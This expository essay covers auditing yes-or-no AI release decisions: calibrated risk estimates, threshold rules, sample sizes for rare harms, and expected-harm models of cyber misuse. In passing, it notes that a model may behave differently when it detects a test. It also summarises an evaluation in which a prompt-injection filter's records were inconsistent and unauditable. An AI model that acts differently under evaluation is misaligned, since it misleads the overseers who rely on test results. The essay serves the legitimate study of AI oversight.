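# Auditing yes-or-no release decisions based on calibrated risk estimates

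## What a release decision is and what outsiders can see of it

A release decision is the choice to release or withhold an AI model, a form of access to it, or one of its outputs. Developers make this choice every few months for whole models and leave it to automated safety checks for single answers, each time someone uses the service. Both kinds of decision are based on an estimate of how likely harm is. The estimate can be any number from 0 to 1, but the decision has only two possible outcomes, so some rule, written or unwritten, has to connect them. In an audit, an outsider tries to establish what the estimate was, what rule the developer applied to it, whether the developer followed that rule, and whether there were good reasons for the estimate and the rule.

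### Models and single outputs

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, from the public and gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, keeps this split: anyone can use the new Fable, but organisations must apply for the new Mythos.

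The form of access changes the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a model's estimated harm by a factor that depends on how people access it. The factor is 1 when anyone can send requests to the developer's servers and below 1 when only vetted customers can. It can rise above 1 for open weights, meaning files that anyone may download, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. Developers can also suspend and restore access through their own servers, as Anthropic later did with both June models, but they cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

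A release decision can concern a single output, as when a homework app generates an answer and checks it for harm before showing it to a pupil. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes how to do this with the company's free moderation model. The developer requests scores alongside the generated text, then filters the text or sends it for review. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the model's outputs as one overall yes-or-no flag, a flag for each category of harm and a score for each category. In this example, the app shows an answer that scores 0.004 for violence and holds back one that scores 0.7.

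When a system withholds an answer, the user can still get one from another model. If Fable 5's classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) detect a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the flagged requests are harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

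### Estimates and rules

A risk estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the estimated probability of a specified harm. The harm must be specified clearly enough that someone could later say whether it happened. "This answer breaks the policy on violence" meets that requirement, as does "within a year of public release, someone uses this model in an attack that costs more than a billion dollars". "This model is dangerous" is too vague. When the estimate is of money or lives rather than a probability, as in Anterola and colleagues' model of cyber misuse, it is called expected harm.

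This description closely fits checks on single outputs, but it simplifies model releases. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, for example, describes what a model can do and includes no probability. Using a single number for a whole model is still useful because it exposes problems that vaguer criteria also have.

An estimator is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns the estimate r, the harm occurs in a fraction r. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) puts the idea in terms of weather: on the days with a forecast of 60%, it rains 60% of the time. In symbols, let p(x) be the estimate for case x, and let y be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Calibration then requires

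E[y | p(x) = r] = r

for every value r that the estimator ever states. Kivlichan, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, makes a claim of this type for OpenAI's scores, which the 2024 post presents as a more accurate representation of the probability that content violates policy. Calibration belongs to a collection of estimates and never to one alone. A moderation service produces enough scores for someone to test it. A developer that releases a few models a year does not.

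A decision rule turns an estimate into a release decision or a probability of release. Let d(r) be the probability of release at estimate r. Under a threshold rule with threshold t, d(r) is 1 when r is below t and 0 otherwise, so an estimate exactly at the threshold means withholding. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated harm check that also withholds at the threshold, but its threshold applies to the increase in the log-odds of harm rather than to a probability.

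Under a randomised rule, d(r) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for at least some estimates. Suppose d(0.9%) is 0.8. A program draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the developer releases if the number is below 0.8, so a draw of 0.31 leads to release. The draw is recorded as the seed, and anyone who has it can recompute the decision.

In a hypothetical example, the 0.9% case, a developer estimates the probability of a specified harm at 0.9%, applies a threshold rule with the threshold at 1%, and releases the model. The safety margin, which is the gap kept between the estimate and the threshold to allow for error in the estimate, is 0.1 percentage points.

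### A calibrated forecaster that cannot tell cases apart

Even if that estimate came from a calibrated source, it might give almost no information about the case at hand. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests. Of these, 9,000 are routine, and answering them leads to harm 9 times, a rate of 0.1%. The other 1,000 are risky, and answering them leads to harm 81 times, a rate of 8.1%. The overall rate is 90 harms in 10,000 requests, or 0.9%.

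One forecaster ignores the requests and estimates a 0.9% risk for every one. Harm occurs in 0.9% of all cases, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster reads the requests, estimates 0.1% for the routine ones and 8.1% for the risky ones, and is also perfectly calibrated. With the threshold at 1%, a developer who uses the first forecaster's estimates releases all 10,000 answers and causes 90 harms. A developer who uses the second forecaster's estimates releases 9,000 answers and causes 9 harms. If the average risk had been 1.1%, the developer using the first forecaster would have withheld every answer, even to routine requests such as homework help.

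*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) draws the same contrast between a forecaster that uses its observations and one that always returns the overall average. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that the best possible predictor is calibrated, but that calibration is a strictly weaker property. The uninformed forecaster lacks sharpness, also called refinement, which is the information its estimates carry about individual cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points to the Brier score as a standard measure that covers both properties. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For the 10,000 requests, the score is about 0.0089 for the uninformed forecaster and 0.0083 for the informed one. Neither has any calibration error,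 so the whole difference is due to sharpness. The difference looks small because harm is rare, but it accounts for 81 of the 90 harms.

A slightly miscalibrated estimator can even serve the developer better than a calibrated but uninformed one. Suppose a third forecaster states 0.2% for routine requests and 7% for risky ones, and both figures are wrong. At a threshold of 1%, the developer makes the same decisions as it would with the fully informed forecaster. The uninformed forecaster doesn't outperform the third at any threshold, since the two lead to identical decisions at thresholds up to 0.2% or above 7%. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a similar example about rain. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, but a slightly miscalibrated rival with some real information never leaves a decision-maker worse off on average, whatever the payoffs. An auditor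 therefore learns little from proof of calibration without also knowing how finely the estimates separate cases.

### Reproduced, replicated, audited, justified

A release decision can "hold up" in four senses. It is reproducible if the same recorded inputs, rule and seed give the same decision. It is replicable if a fresh evaluation with new data gives the same decision with high probability. It is auditable if an outsider can check, from what the developer discloses, whether the developer followed the stated rule. It is justified if reasons that an outsider can examine support the estimate, the rule and the threshold.

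Decisions made by applying fixed rules to logged inputs are easy to reproduce, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes, because rerunning the rules must return the same answer. Reproducing a decision is harder when the process includes an AI model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites tests in which frontier models were only 50 to 96 percent repeatable on identical inputs. Small models in the same tests were almost perfectly repeatable but were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time.

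The decision in the 0.9% case can be reproducible without being replicable. Suppose the estimate came from 2,000 test prompts, and 18 drew harmful answers. Anyone who divides 18 by 2,000 and compares the result with 1% will reach "release" every time. But if the true rate is 0.9%, a new set of 2,000 prompts has about a 35% chance of drawing 20 or more harmful answers, which would change the decision to "withhold".

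A release decision can be replicable but not auditable. Suppose a small translation model has a true risk of about 0.01%. Any competent team that tested it afresh would estimate a risk far below 1%. But if the developer publishes neither its estimate nor its threshold, outsiders cannot check whether it had a rule or followed it. Frontier developers have left similar gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had not explained how it defined certain thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

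The uninformed forecaster shows that a decision can be auditable without being justified. Suppose the developer publishes all 10,000 estimates, all 10,000 decisions and the threshold. An auditor can confirm that every estimate was 0.9%, below the 1% threshold, and that every answer was released as the rule required. The decisions pass the audit, but the developer still had no good reason to release the 1,000 risky answers. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) defines auditability to mean that a reviewer can identify the model version, rerun the evaluation, reconstruct the thresholds and see the calibration evidence. The definition explicitly excludes "a guarantee of correctness".

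A developer may be able to answer one of the four questions but not another. For example, it may have excellent reasons for a randomised rule but lose the seed, and so be unable to reproduce a decision it can fully defend. A system can also fail on several questions at once. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined the records of a filter against malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI system reads. The filter was supposed to refuse every request that scored at or above a block threshold. But all the refusals under that rule fell within the first 48 requests, and the same request could pass or fail depending on its place in the queue, because one component carried information over from earlier requests. The block threshold could not be checked either, because the system had not logged the score it applied to.

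### What an outsider may see

How fully an outsider can answer any of these questions depends on what the developer discloses. Each level of disclosure adds one item to the level before it.

| Level | The outsider sees | In the 0.9% case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The estimate alone | "0.9%" |
| 2 | Also the decision | The model is on sale |
| 3 | Also the rule | "Release below 1%" |
| 4 | Also the seed | Nothing to add, as the rule involves no chance |
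| 5 | Also the evidence behind the estimate | The 2,000 prompts, the answers and the grading |
| 6 | Also later outcomes | Harms on record since release |

Developers who use OpenAI's moderation model are at level 2 because they can see the scores and the flags, but not the threshold that turns a score into a flag. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user asked OpenAI to include the threshold with each result so that developers wouldn't have to guess it. Fable 5's users are not on the scale. They learn the decision, which is that Anthropic has rerouted a request, but Anthropic's announcement includes no score or threshold.

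Ordinary logs tend to leave out much of what an auditor needs. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, lists six questions an auditor might ask after a decision and counts how many the auditor could answer from the record alone. A conventional log of what the system admitted or rejected was enough to answer two. The fuller decision record that the paper proposes was enough to answer all six, including whether the auditor could derive the decision again and check it.

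Level 5 usually requires more than published information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or held back bad results, and that some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential. The paper proposes four grades of audit, each with deeper access to non-public material than the last. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Level 6 takes time and is incomplete, because there is no record of the harm a withheld answer might have caused.

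The phrase "only the estimate is observed" usually describes level 1 or level 2, so it helps to specify which. Once customers can use a model, everyone who has seen the 0.9% estimate also knows that the developer decided to release it. Strictly, level 1 arises before the developer has decided, or when the decision stays hidden, as it would if a company substituted a weaker model's answers without telling users. It arises more often when a model has not been released, because the developer may have refused, delayed or not yet decided, and an outsider who has read an estimate of 1.4% cannot tell which.

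## What calibration guarantees to someone who must decide

Perfect calibration gives a decision-maker two guarantees, which Gopalan and colleagues call "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss the decision-maker expects from acting on the estimates equals the average loss that results. No regrets means that the decision-maker could not have lowered that loss by remapping the estimates, such as by treating every 0.9% as 2%. Both guarantees hold whatever losses the decision-maker assigns to harm and to withholding, but they are much weaker for estimators that are only nearly calibrated.

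### Why the guarantees hold

In the example of the 10,000 chatbot requests, suppose that each harm is a loss of 100 units and each withheld answer a loss of 1. Releasing an answer then has the lower expected loss whenever its risk is below 1%. A developer who acts on the informed forecaster's estimates withholds only the 1,000 risky answers, and expects to lose 900 units to 9 harms and 1,000 units to withheld answers. Because the forecaster is calibrated, 9 harms do occur, and the actual loss is 1,900 units. The loss would have been 9,000 units if the developer had released every answer, and 10,000 if it had withheld them all.

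The uninformed forecaster, who estimates 0.9% for every request, offers the same guarantees. The developer releases everything and, as expected, loses 9,000 units to 90 harms. The only alternative for someone who sees just "0.9%" is to withhold everything, which would lose more. The developer therefore has no regrets, despite losing almost five times as much as with the informed forecaster, because the guarantee compares a decision-maker only with others who see the same estimates.

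The general argument is short. Let L(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y. Among the cases with estimate r, calibration fixes the frequency of harm at r, so the average loss from action a is

E[L(a, y) | p(x) = r] = (1 − r) L(a, 0) + r L(a, 1).

If the risk estimates are calibrated, the decision-maker's average loss equals the loss they expected from those estimates. Because they chose the action with the lowest expected loss for each estimate, remapping their decisions to other actions can't reduce the average loss.

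The argument also works in reverse. If harm occurs at a rate q among the cases with estimate r, and q differs from r, then someone whose threshold lies between r and q will take the wrong action in all those cases. Swap regret is the most that a decision-maker could have gained by applying one fixed remapping to the estimates. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 work with the result that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if acting on its forecasts leaves no swap regret in any decision problem.

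### Almost calibrated and always wrong

Real estimators are at best nearly calibrated, and a threshold can turn a tiny error into a large loss. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days that stay dry and a 49.99% chance on the half when it rains. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% carries it only on the dry days. Yet changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated.

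The same can happen at a release threshold of 1%. Suppose a safety check estimates a 1.01% risk of harm for 9,900 requests, all harmless, and a 0.99% risk for another 100, all harmful. A developer who follows the threshold rule withholds every harmless answer and releases every harmful one. With the losses used above, the total loss is 19,900 units, compared with 10,000 for either releasing everything or withholding everything.

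Whether such a forecaster counts as nearly calibrated depends on the measure. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between an estimate and the frequency of harm among the cases that receive it:

ECE = E | p(x) − E[y | p(x)] |.

For the umbrella forecaster, this is 0.5001. Distance to calibration, the smallest average change in the estimates that would make them calibrated, is 0.0001. Calibration decision loss, which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest swap regret across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is 1 for the umbrella forecaster, because doing the opposite every day would raise the payoff from 0 to 1.

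Hu and Wu also proved that calibration decision loss is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE. A small ECE therefore protects a decision-maker, but how small it must be depends on the harm rate. In the safety check example, ECE is only about 0.02, although every decision is wrong. A forecaster who always says 0% has an ECE equal to the harm rate, so if a harm occurs once in 10,000 cases, these useless forecasts have an ECE of 0.0001.

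### What noise repairs

The umbrella forecaster does so badly because a tiny difference between two forecasts reverses the decision. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them limits the loss. Suppose the forecaster is at distance ε from calibration and the noise has a typical size of σ. The noise makes the forecasts less accurate, which adds a loss of order σ. But it also blurs the difference between this forecaster and a nearby calibrated one, so that difference adds a loss of only order ε/σ. The total is smallest when σ is about √ε, which leaves a decision loss of order √ε.

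In the umbrella example, ε is 0.0001, so √ε is 0.01, or one percentage point. With noise drawn uniformly between −1 and +1 percentage points, the umbrella carrier makes the wrong choice on 50.5% of days instead of every day. The same noise reduces the developer's loss in the safety-check example from 19,900 units to about 10,050.

In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) compare a forecaster who is always just on the right side of 50% with one who is always just on the wrong side. Adding noise to the forecasts makes both nearly equivalent to a forecaster who always says 50%. The bad forecaster's expected loss falls from 1 to about 1/2, which is still no better than ignoring the estimates, and the good forecaster's rises from 0 to about 1/2. Noise protects against misleading fine differences but also erases useful ones. They also show that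 rounding each forecast to a grid with a random starting point has the same effect as adding uniform noise, so a developer could use either.

No method that sees only the forecasts can guarantee a loss smaller than order √ε. Hartline and colleagues construct a forecaster for which every such method loses at least √ε/2 compared with a nearby calibrated forecaster. They chose this comparison because calibration alone would be too easy to achieve, since a method could replace a whole batch of forecasts with their average and discard all the information in them.

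A developer who can use past outcomes to improve the forecaster can get a better guarantee by aiming directly at low calibration decision loss than by starting from a low distance to calibration and adding noise afterwards. Over T successive forecasts, known methods that take the direct approach achieve a loss of about 1/√T, while adding noise afterwards cannot guarantee better than order 1/T^(1/3). For a million forecasts, that is roughly 0.001 against 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

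### Which claims an outsider can test

Gopalan and colleagues (2025) explain that no finite sample of estimates and outcomes is enough for an auditor to check ECE or calibration decision loss in general. This is because an estimate may occur only once. If a safety check estimates a 0.9137% risk of harm for one request and never gives that number again, the auditor can't tell whether it was right from whether that one request led to harm.

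Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that this difficulty exists in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. They consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample of any size, all the forecasts are different, so someone with hindsight could remap each one to the outcome that followed. Under squared-error loss, this remapping appears to reduce the loss by at least 1/9 per case, although the forecaster's true swap regret is zero. Any measure that covers every possible remapping will therefore show a large error in the sample even when the true error is zero.

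Claims about ranges of estimates are easier to test. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose cutoff calibration error, the largest value over all intervals I of

| E[(y − p(x)) · 1{p(x) ∈ I}] |,

where the last factor is 1 if the estimate lies in I and 0 otherwise. To compute it from a sample, an auditor takes the cases with estimates in some range, subtracts the number of harms forecast from the number that occurred, and divides by the size of the whole sample. The error is the largest such gap, ignoring its sign, for any range.

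Cutoff calibration error gives a narrower guarantee than ECE. Rossellini and colleagues prove that someone who uses a threshold rule loses at most twice the cutoff calibration error compared with the best monotone remapping, meaning one that never reverses the order of the estimates. For a yes-or-no decision, a monotone remapping amounts to moving the threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover rules such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%, or reversing the order of the estimates, which would have helped the umbrella carrier.

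| Measure | Umbrella example | What a low value guarantees | Testable from a finite sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.5001 | Little to gain from any remapping | Not in general |
| Calibration decision loss | 1 | Little to gain from any remapping | Not in general |
| Distance to calibration | 0.0001 | Nothing at a threshold, unless one adds noise | Yes, to within a constant factor |
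| Cutoff calibration error | 0.25 | Little to gain from moving the threshold | Yes |

Testing cutoff calibration error can still require a very large sample. With n independent cases, the measured error is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 22.4/√n, so guaranteeing a measurement within 0.01 of the true error takes about five million cases. This is a worst-case bound, and the measurement may be much closer. But a margin of 0.01 would be of little use for a threshold that is itself 0.01.

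Another approach is to round the estimates before acting on them, so that many cases share each value. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure based on this rounding that bounds how much a decision-maker who also rounds could gain from any remapping. Its sampling error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T for T cases. With ordinary binning into about T^(1/3) equal bins, the error shrinks only as 1/T^(1/3). With a million cases, that means 100 bins, each one percentage point wide, so the test can't separate estimates of 0.1% from estimates of 0.9%.

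Testing gets harder when losses depend on more than whether a harm occurred, for instance on its type and severity. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies decision calibration, a weaker form of calibration that requires predicted and actual losses to match on average for the decisions people would make. Its results show that hard cut-offs make estimates harder to check as well as riskier to act on. Let m be the number of features needed to describe how losses depend on outcomes. If people always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, an auditor needs at least on the order of √m cases to verify decision calibration. If they randomise, with probabilities that change smoothly with the predicted losses, the number of cases needed does not depend on m.

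### How many harm-free cases a low risk requires

For rare harms, even the simplest claim, that the overall risk is below some figure, requires many cases. If the true risk is 1%, the chance that n independent cases all pass without harm is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An auditor who has seen 299 independent cases, none of them harmful, can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a risk of 10%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The number of cases needed is approximately 3 divided by the risk.

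Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1% takes 299 cases if none of them results in harm, and 473 if one does. In the 0.9% case, where 18 of 2,000 test prompts drew harmful answers, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 1.3%. The estimate is below the threshold, but the test doesn't rule out a risk above it.

These numbers assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts may be variations on a few themes, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. More prompts of the same kind would not solve either problem.

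Kaur also calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, should shift an auditor's beliefs. Suppose the auditor is unsure whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. If all 520 prompts in the public benchmark AdvBench come back clean, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is barely any evidence. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and still double the lower one.

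A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Kaur imagines a red team, a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour, with a 90% chance of success against a dangerous model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One failed attempt by this team would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. These success rates are illustrative, and an auditor would need evidence of both before relying on such a test, because a team that succeeds equally often against dangerous and acceptable models provides no evidence about which kind it is testing.

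Catastrophic-risk estimates for whole models are harder still to test, because each release counts as only one case. Showing that the average risk per release is below 0.1% would take 2,995 releases without a catastrophe. A developer with four releases a year would need about 750 years, and its models are unlikely to stay comparable for that long. The estimate might still be right, but a record of outcomes can't show that it is calibrated. Support for the estimate has to come from evidence about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

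Breaking the risk into steps can also reduce the number of tests. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm despite the safeguards. Suppose 299 trials produce no failure, and in a separate test the safeguards contain all 299 deliberately caused failures. Each probability is then below 1% with 95% confidence, so the risk of harm is below 1 in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence. This takes about 600 trials instead of 30,000. But the failures in the second test must resemble those that occur in use. If the requests that cause real failures are also the ones that get past the safeguards, the calculation will understate the risk. It also leaves out harm that needs no failure, such as deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended.

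### A correction that cleared patients who later died

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how aggregate figures can hide the cases that matter most. It examines a triage system using the records of 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. A model scored each patient's risk of death. The system then listed the outcomes it could not rule out, and this list was meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. If survival was the only outcome listed, the system cleared the patient without human review. All other patients went to a clinician.

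The model was built on patients with a higher death rate than the new patients, so the researchers shifted every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale until the average matched the death rate in a sample of the new patients. For a model based on clinical data, this correction reduced the share of patients who needed human review from 100% to 42.5%. The share whose list contained the true outcome fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. These figures don't show that the system now cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die, up from none before the correction.

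The 90% target applies to all patients together, and most of them survived. With deaths at 22.8%, the system can therefore meet the target even if the list includes death for only 56% of the patients who die. The guarantee weakens further as harm becomes rarer. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a system can release all of them and still be right about 99% of answers.

Li and colleagues also tried setting separate cut-offs for patients who died and patients who survived. The system then cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but clinicians had to review 95.6% of all patients. The method needed at least nine deaths in the sample used to set the cut-offs, but a typical sample of 31 patients contained about seven.

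The results are averages over 200 random splits of one small data set, and they varied widely between splits. For a second model, based on features of medical scans, the correction made almost no difference, though even without it that model cleared about 41% of the patients who died. The study is therefore better evidence that this failure can occur than of how often it does. The researchers could detect the failure because they knew what had happened to every patient, including those the system had not cleared, whereas a developer rarely learns what would have happened if a withheld answer had been released.

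## How a threshold is chosen

A developer can calculate a threshold by comparing what a safe release gains with what a harmful one costs. Suppose that a safe release is worth B, a harmful one costs L, and withholding is worth nothing. If the estimate r is calibrated, a release is worth on average

(1 − r)B − rL,

which is positive when

r < B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. With L = 990, it is about 0.1%. The chatbot developer who lost 100 units for each harm and 1 for each withheld answer was using the 1% threshold, because a harmful release lost 99 units more than withholding did.

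Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, derive the same rule for AI models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Software acts on the model's answer if its probability is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a person. If a review costs C_r and a wrong action costs C_e, the software should act when the probability of error is below C_r/C_e. This is the formula above with B = C_r, since a correct automatic action saves a review, and L = C_e − C_r.

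The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. Brom and Weigang tested it on short requests in Portuguese, with a wrong action counting as ten reviews. For Jev, a fairly well-calibrated commercial model, the formula's threshold led to a loss of 0.248 reviews per request. A threshold fitted to labelled examples did only slightly better, at 0.234. For Laya, an overconfident open-weight model, the formula's threshold led to a loss of 0.99, hardly better than sending every request to a person. When a wrong action counted as 100 reviews, Laya's loss rose to 3.04, three times the loss from not using the model at all. Recalibrating Laya reduced this to 1.28.

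### When nobody agrees on the cost

Two people who accept the same estimate and formula but disagree about L will also disagree about the threshold. If one sets L at 99 and the other at 990, both will release at an estimated risk of 0.05% and withhold at 2%. At 0.9%, the first will release, expecting to gain 0.1 units, and the second will withhold, expecting a release to lose 7.9. More testing won't resolve their disagreement about whether to release unless it moves the estimate below 0.1% or above 1%.

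A developer who is unsure about L can use its average, because the expected value of a release changes in proportion to L. If 99 and 990 are equally likely, the average is 544.5 and the threshold is about 0.18%, which is much closer to the stricter threshold than the looser one. Even a modest chance that the harm is very severe therefore lowers the threshold a lot.

For the worst harms, people may not agree even on a range. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list judgements involved, including how much to value a human life or future generations, and how cautious to be when little is known. They add that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Solving the formula for L/B can make them explicit. A threshold of t implies that L/B = (1 − t)/t, so a developer who adopts a 1% threshold is treating the harm as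 99 times as bad as a safe release is good.

Regulators in other industries have mostly copied thresholds from each other. Some have looked at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. The resulting thresholds vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

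Another approach is to set two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could do the same with the thresholds of 0.1% and 1%. This would not settle the disagreement about L, but the developer would have a duty to reduce the risk in every case the disagreement affects.

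### Expected harm from cyberattacks

The formula gives every harm the same cost, but one cyberattack may cost thousands of dollars and another billions. Anterola and colleagues therefore estimate expected harm. For each type of attack j, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success:

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j.

They then subtract the harm that would occur without the AI model, add up the differences across all types of attack, and scale the total according to the form of access.

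Phishing, the theft of passwords through deceptive messages, is one example. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cause $10,000 of harm each, for a total of $80 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed. The extra 16 million attempts would cause $19.2 billion of harm. This is all the harm the model adds, because existing attacks are assumed to continue as before. If the model also raised their success rate to 12%, the extra harm would be $35.2 billion, so the result depends heavily on who is assumed to use the model.

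Across ten types of attack, the baseline harm is $500 billion a year, and the extra harm is $67.9 billion if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. The table shows how the extra harm changes with the form of access. The range reflects uncertainty about the baseline, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Form of access | Extra harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
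| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion a year. They take the number from California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident. To get below that level, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

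They say that all the parameter values are their own illustrative assumptions, that the calculation does not determine release decisions, and that nobody should use the values to make them without independent validation. The figure for vetted customers is especially fragile because it is below the reference level only as a result of guesses about how many attackers would get past the vetting.

The conclusion about public access is more robust, but it depends little on how any particular model performs. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing, email scams, common malware and ransomware attacks on small firms. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues use this result as its success rate for attacks on large companies. But if a model had failed every attempt, their calculation would still give $49.9 billion,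 about fifty times the reference level. The 60% success rate is also uncertain, because they get 8.4% when they multiply estimates for the separate stages of such an attack.

The model also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, who may be best equipped against these common attacks. Even if defenders stopped all the extra harm from those attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

### Deciding by a risk threshold, or with its help

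Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a developer can use a risk threshold. The direct way is to estimate the risk of a release and add safety measures if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way.

The indirect way is to use the risk threshold to set a capability threshold, the level of capability at which the developer must add safeguards. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, models the steps that lead from a capability to a harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that amount. For each new model, the developer then tests only its capabilities, which can be measured much more reliably than risk.

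Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly and allow direct use as a supplement. In both cases, they say the threshold should inform the decision but not determine it, at least until risk estimates improve. Crossing it might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Anterola and colleagues still followed this advice two years after the paper appeared in June 2024.

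Fixing a threshold in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, for example one about acquiring a biological weapon and another about releasing it. Both effects are weaker if the threshold only informs the decision. Such a threshold is also harder to audit, since an outsider who sees a release above it can't tell whether the company broke its rule or gave more weight to something else.

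In practice, a capability threshold may be only loosely based on estimated risk. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards once it completes the simulated network attack even once. They justify this by the jump from no completions to some, and say the proposal would stand even if their harm figures changed. Those figures don't support setting the threshold there, because they put public access far above the reference level even for a model with no completions.

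### Comparing release with withholding

Withholding an answer doesn't always prevent the harm, because a user may find the same information elsewhere. The harm check that Bengio and colleagues propose allows for this by estimating the probability of a specified harm twice, once supposing that the system releases the answer and once supposing that it abstains. It then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are

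logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The system withholds the answer if

logit(p_release) − logit(p_abstain) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses.

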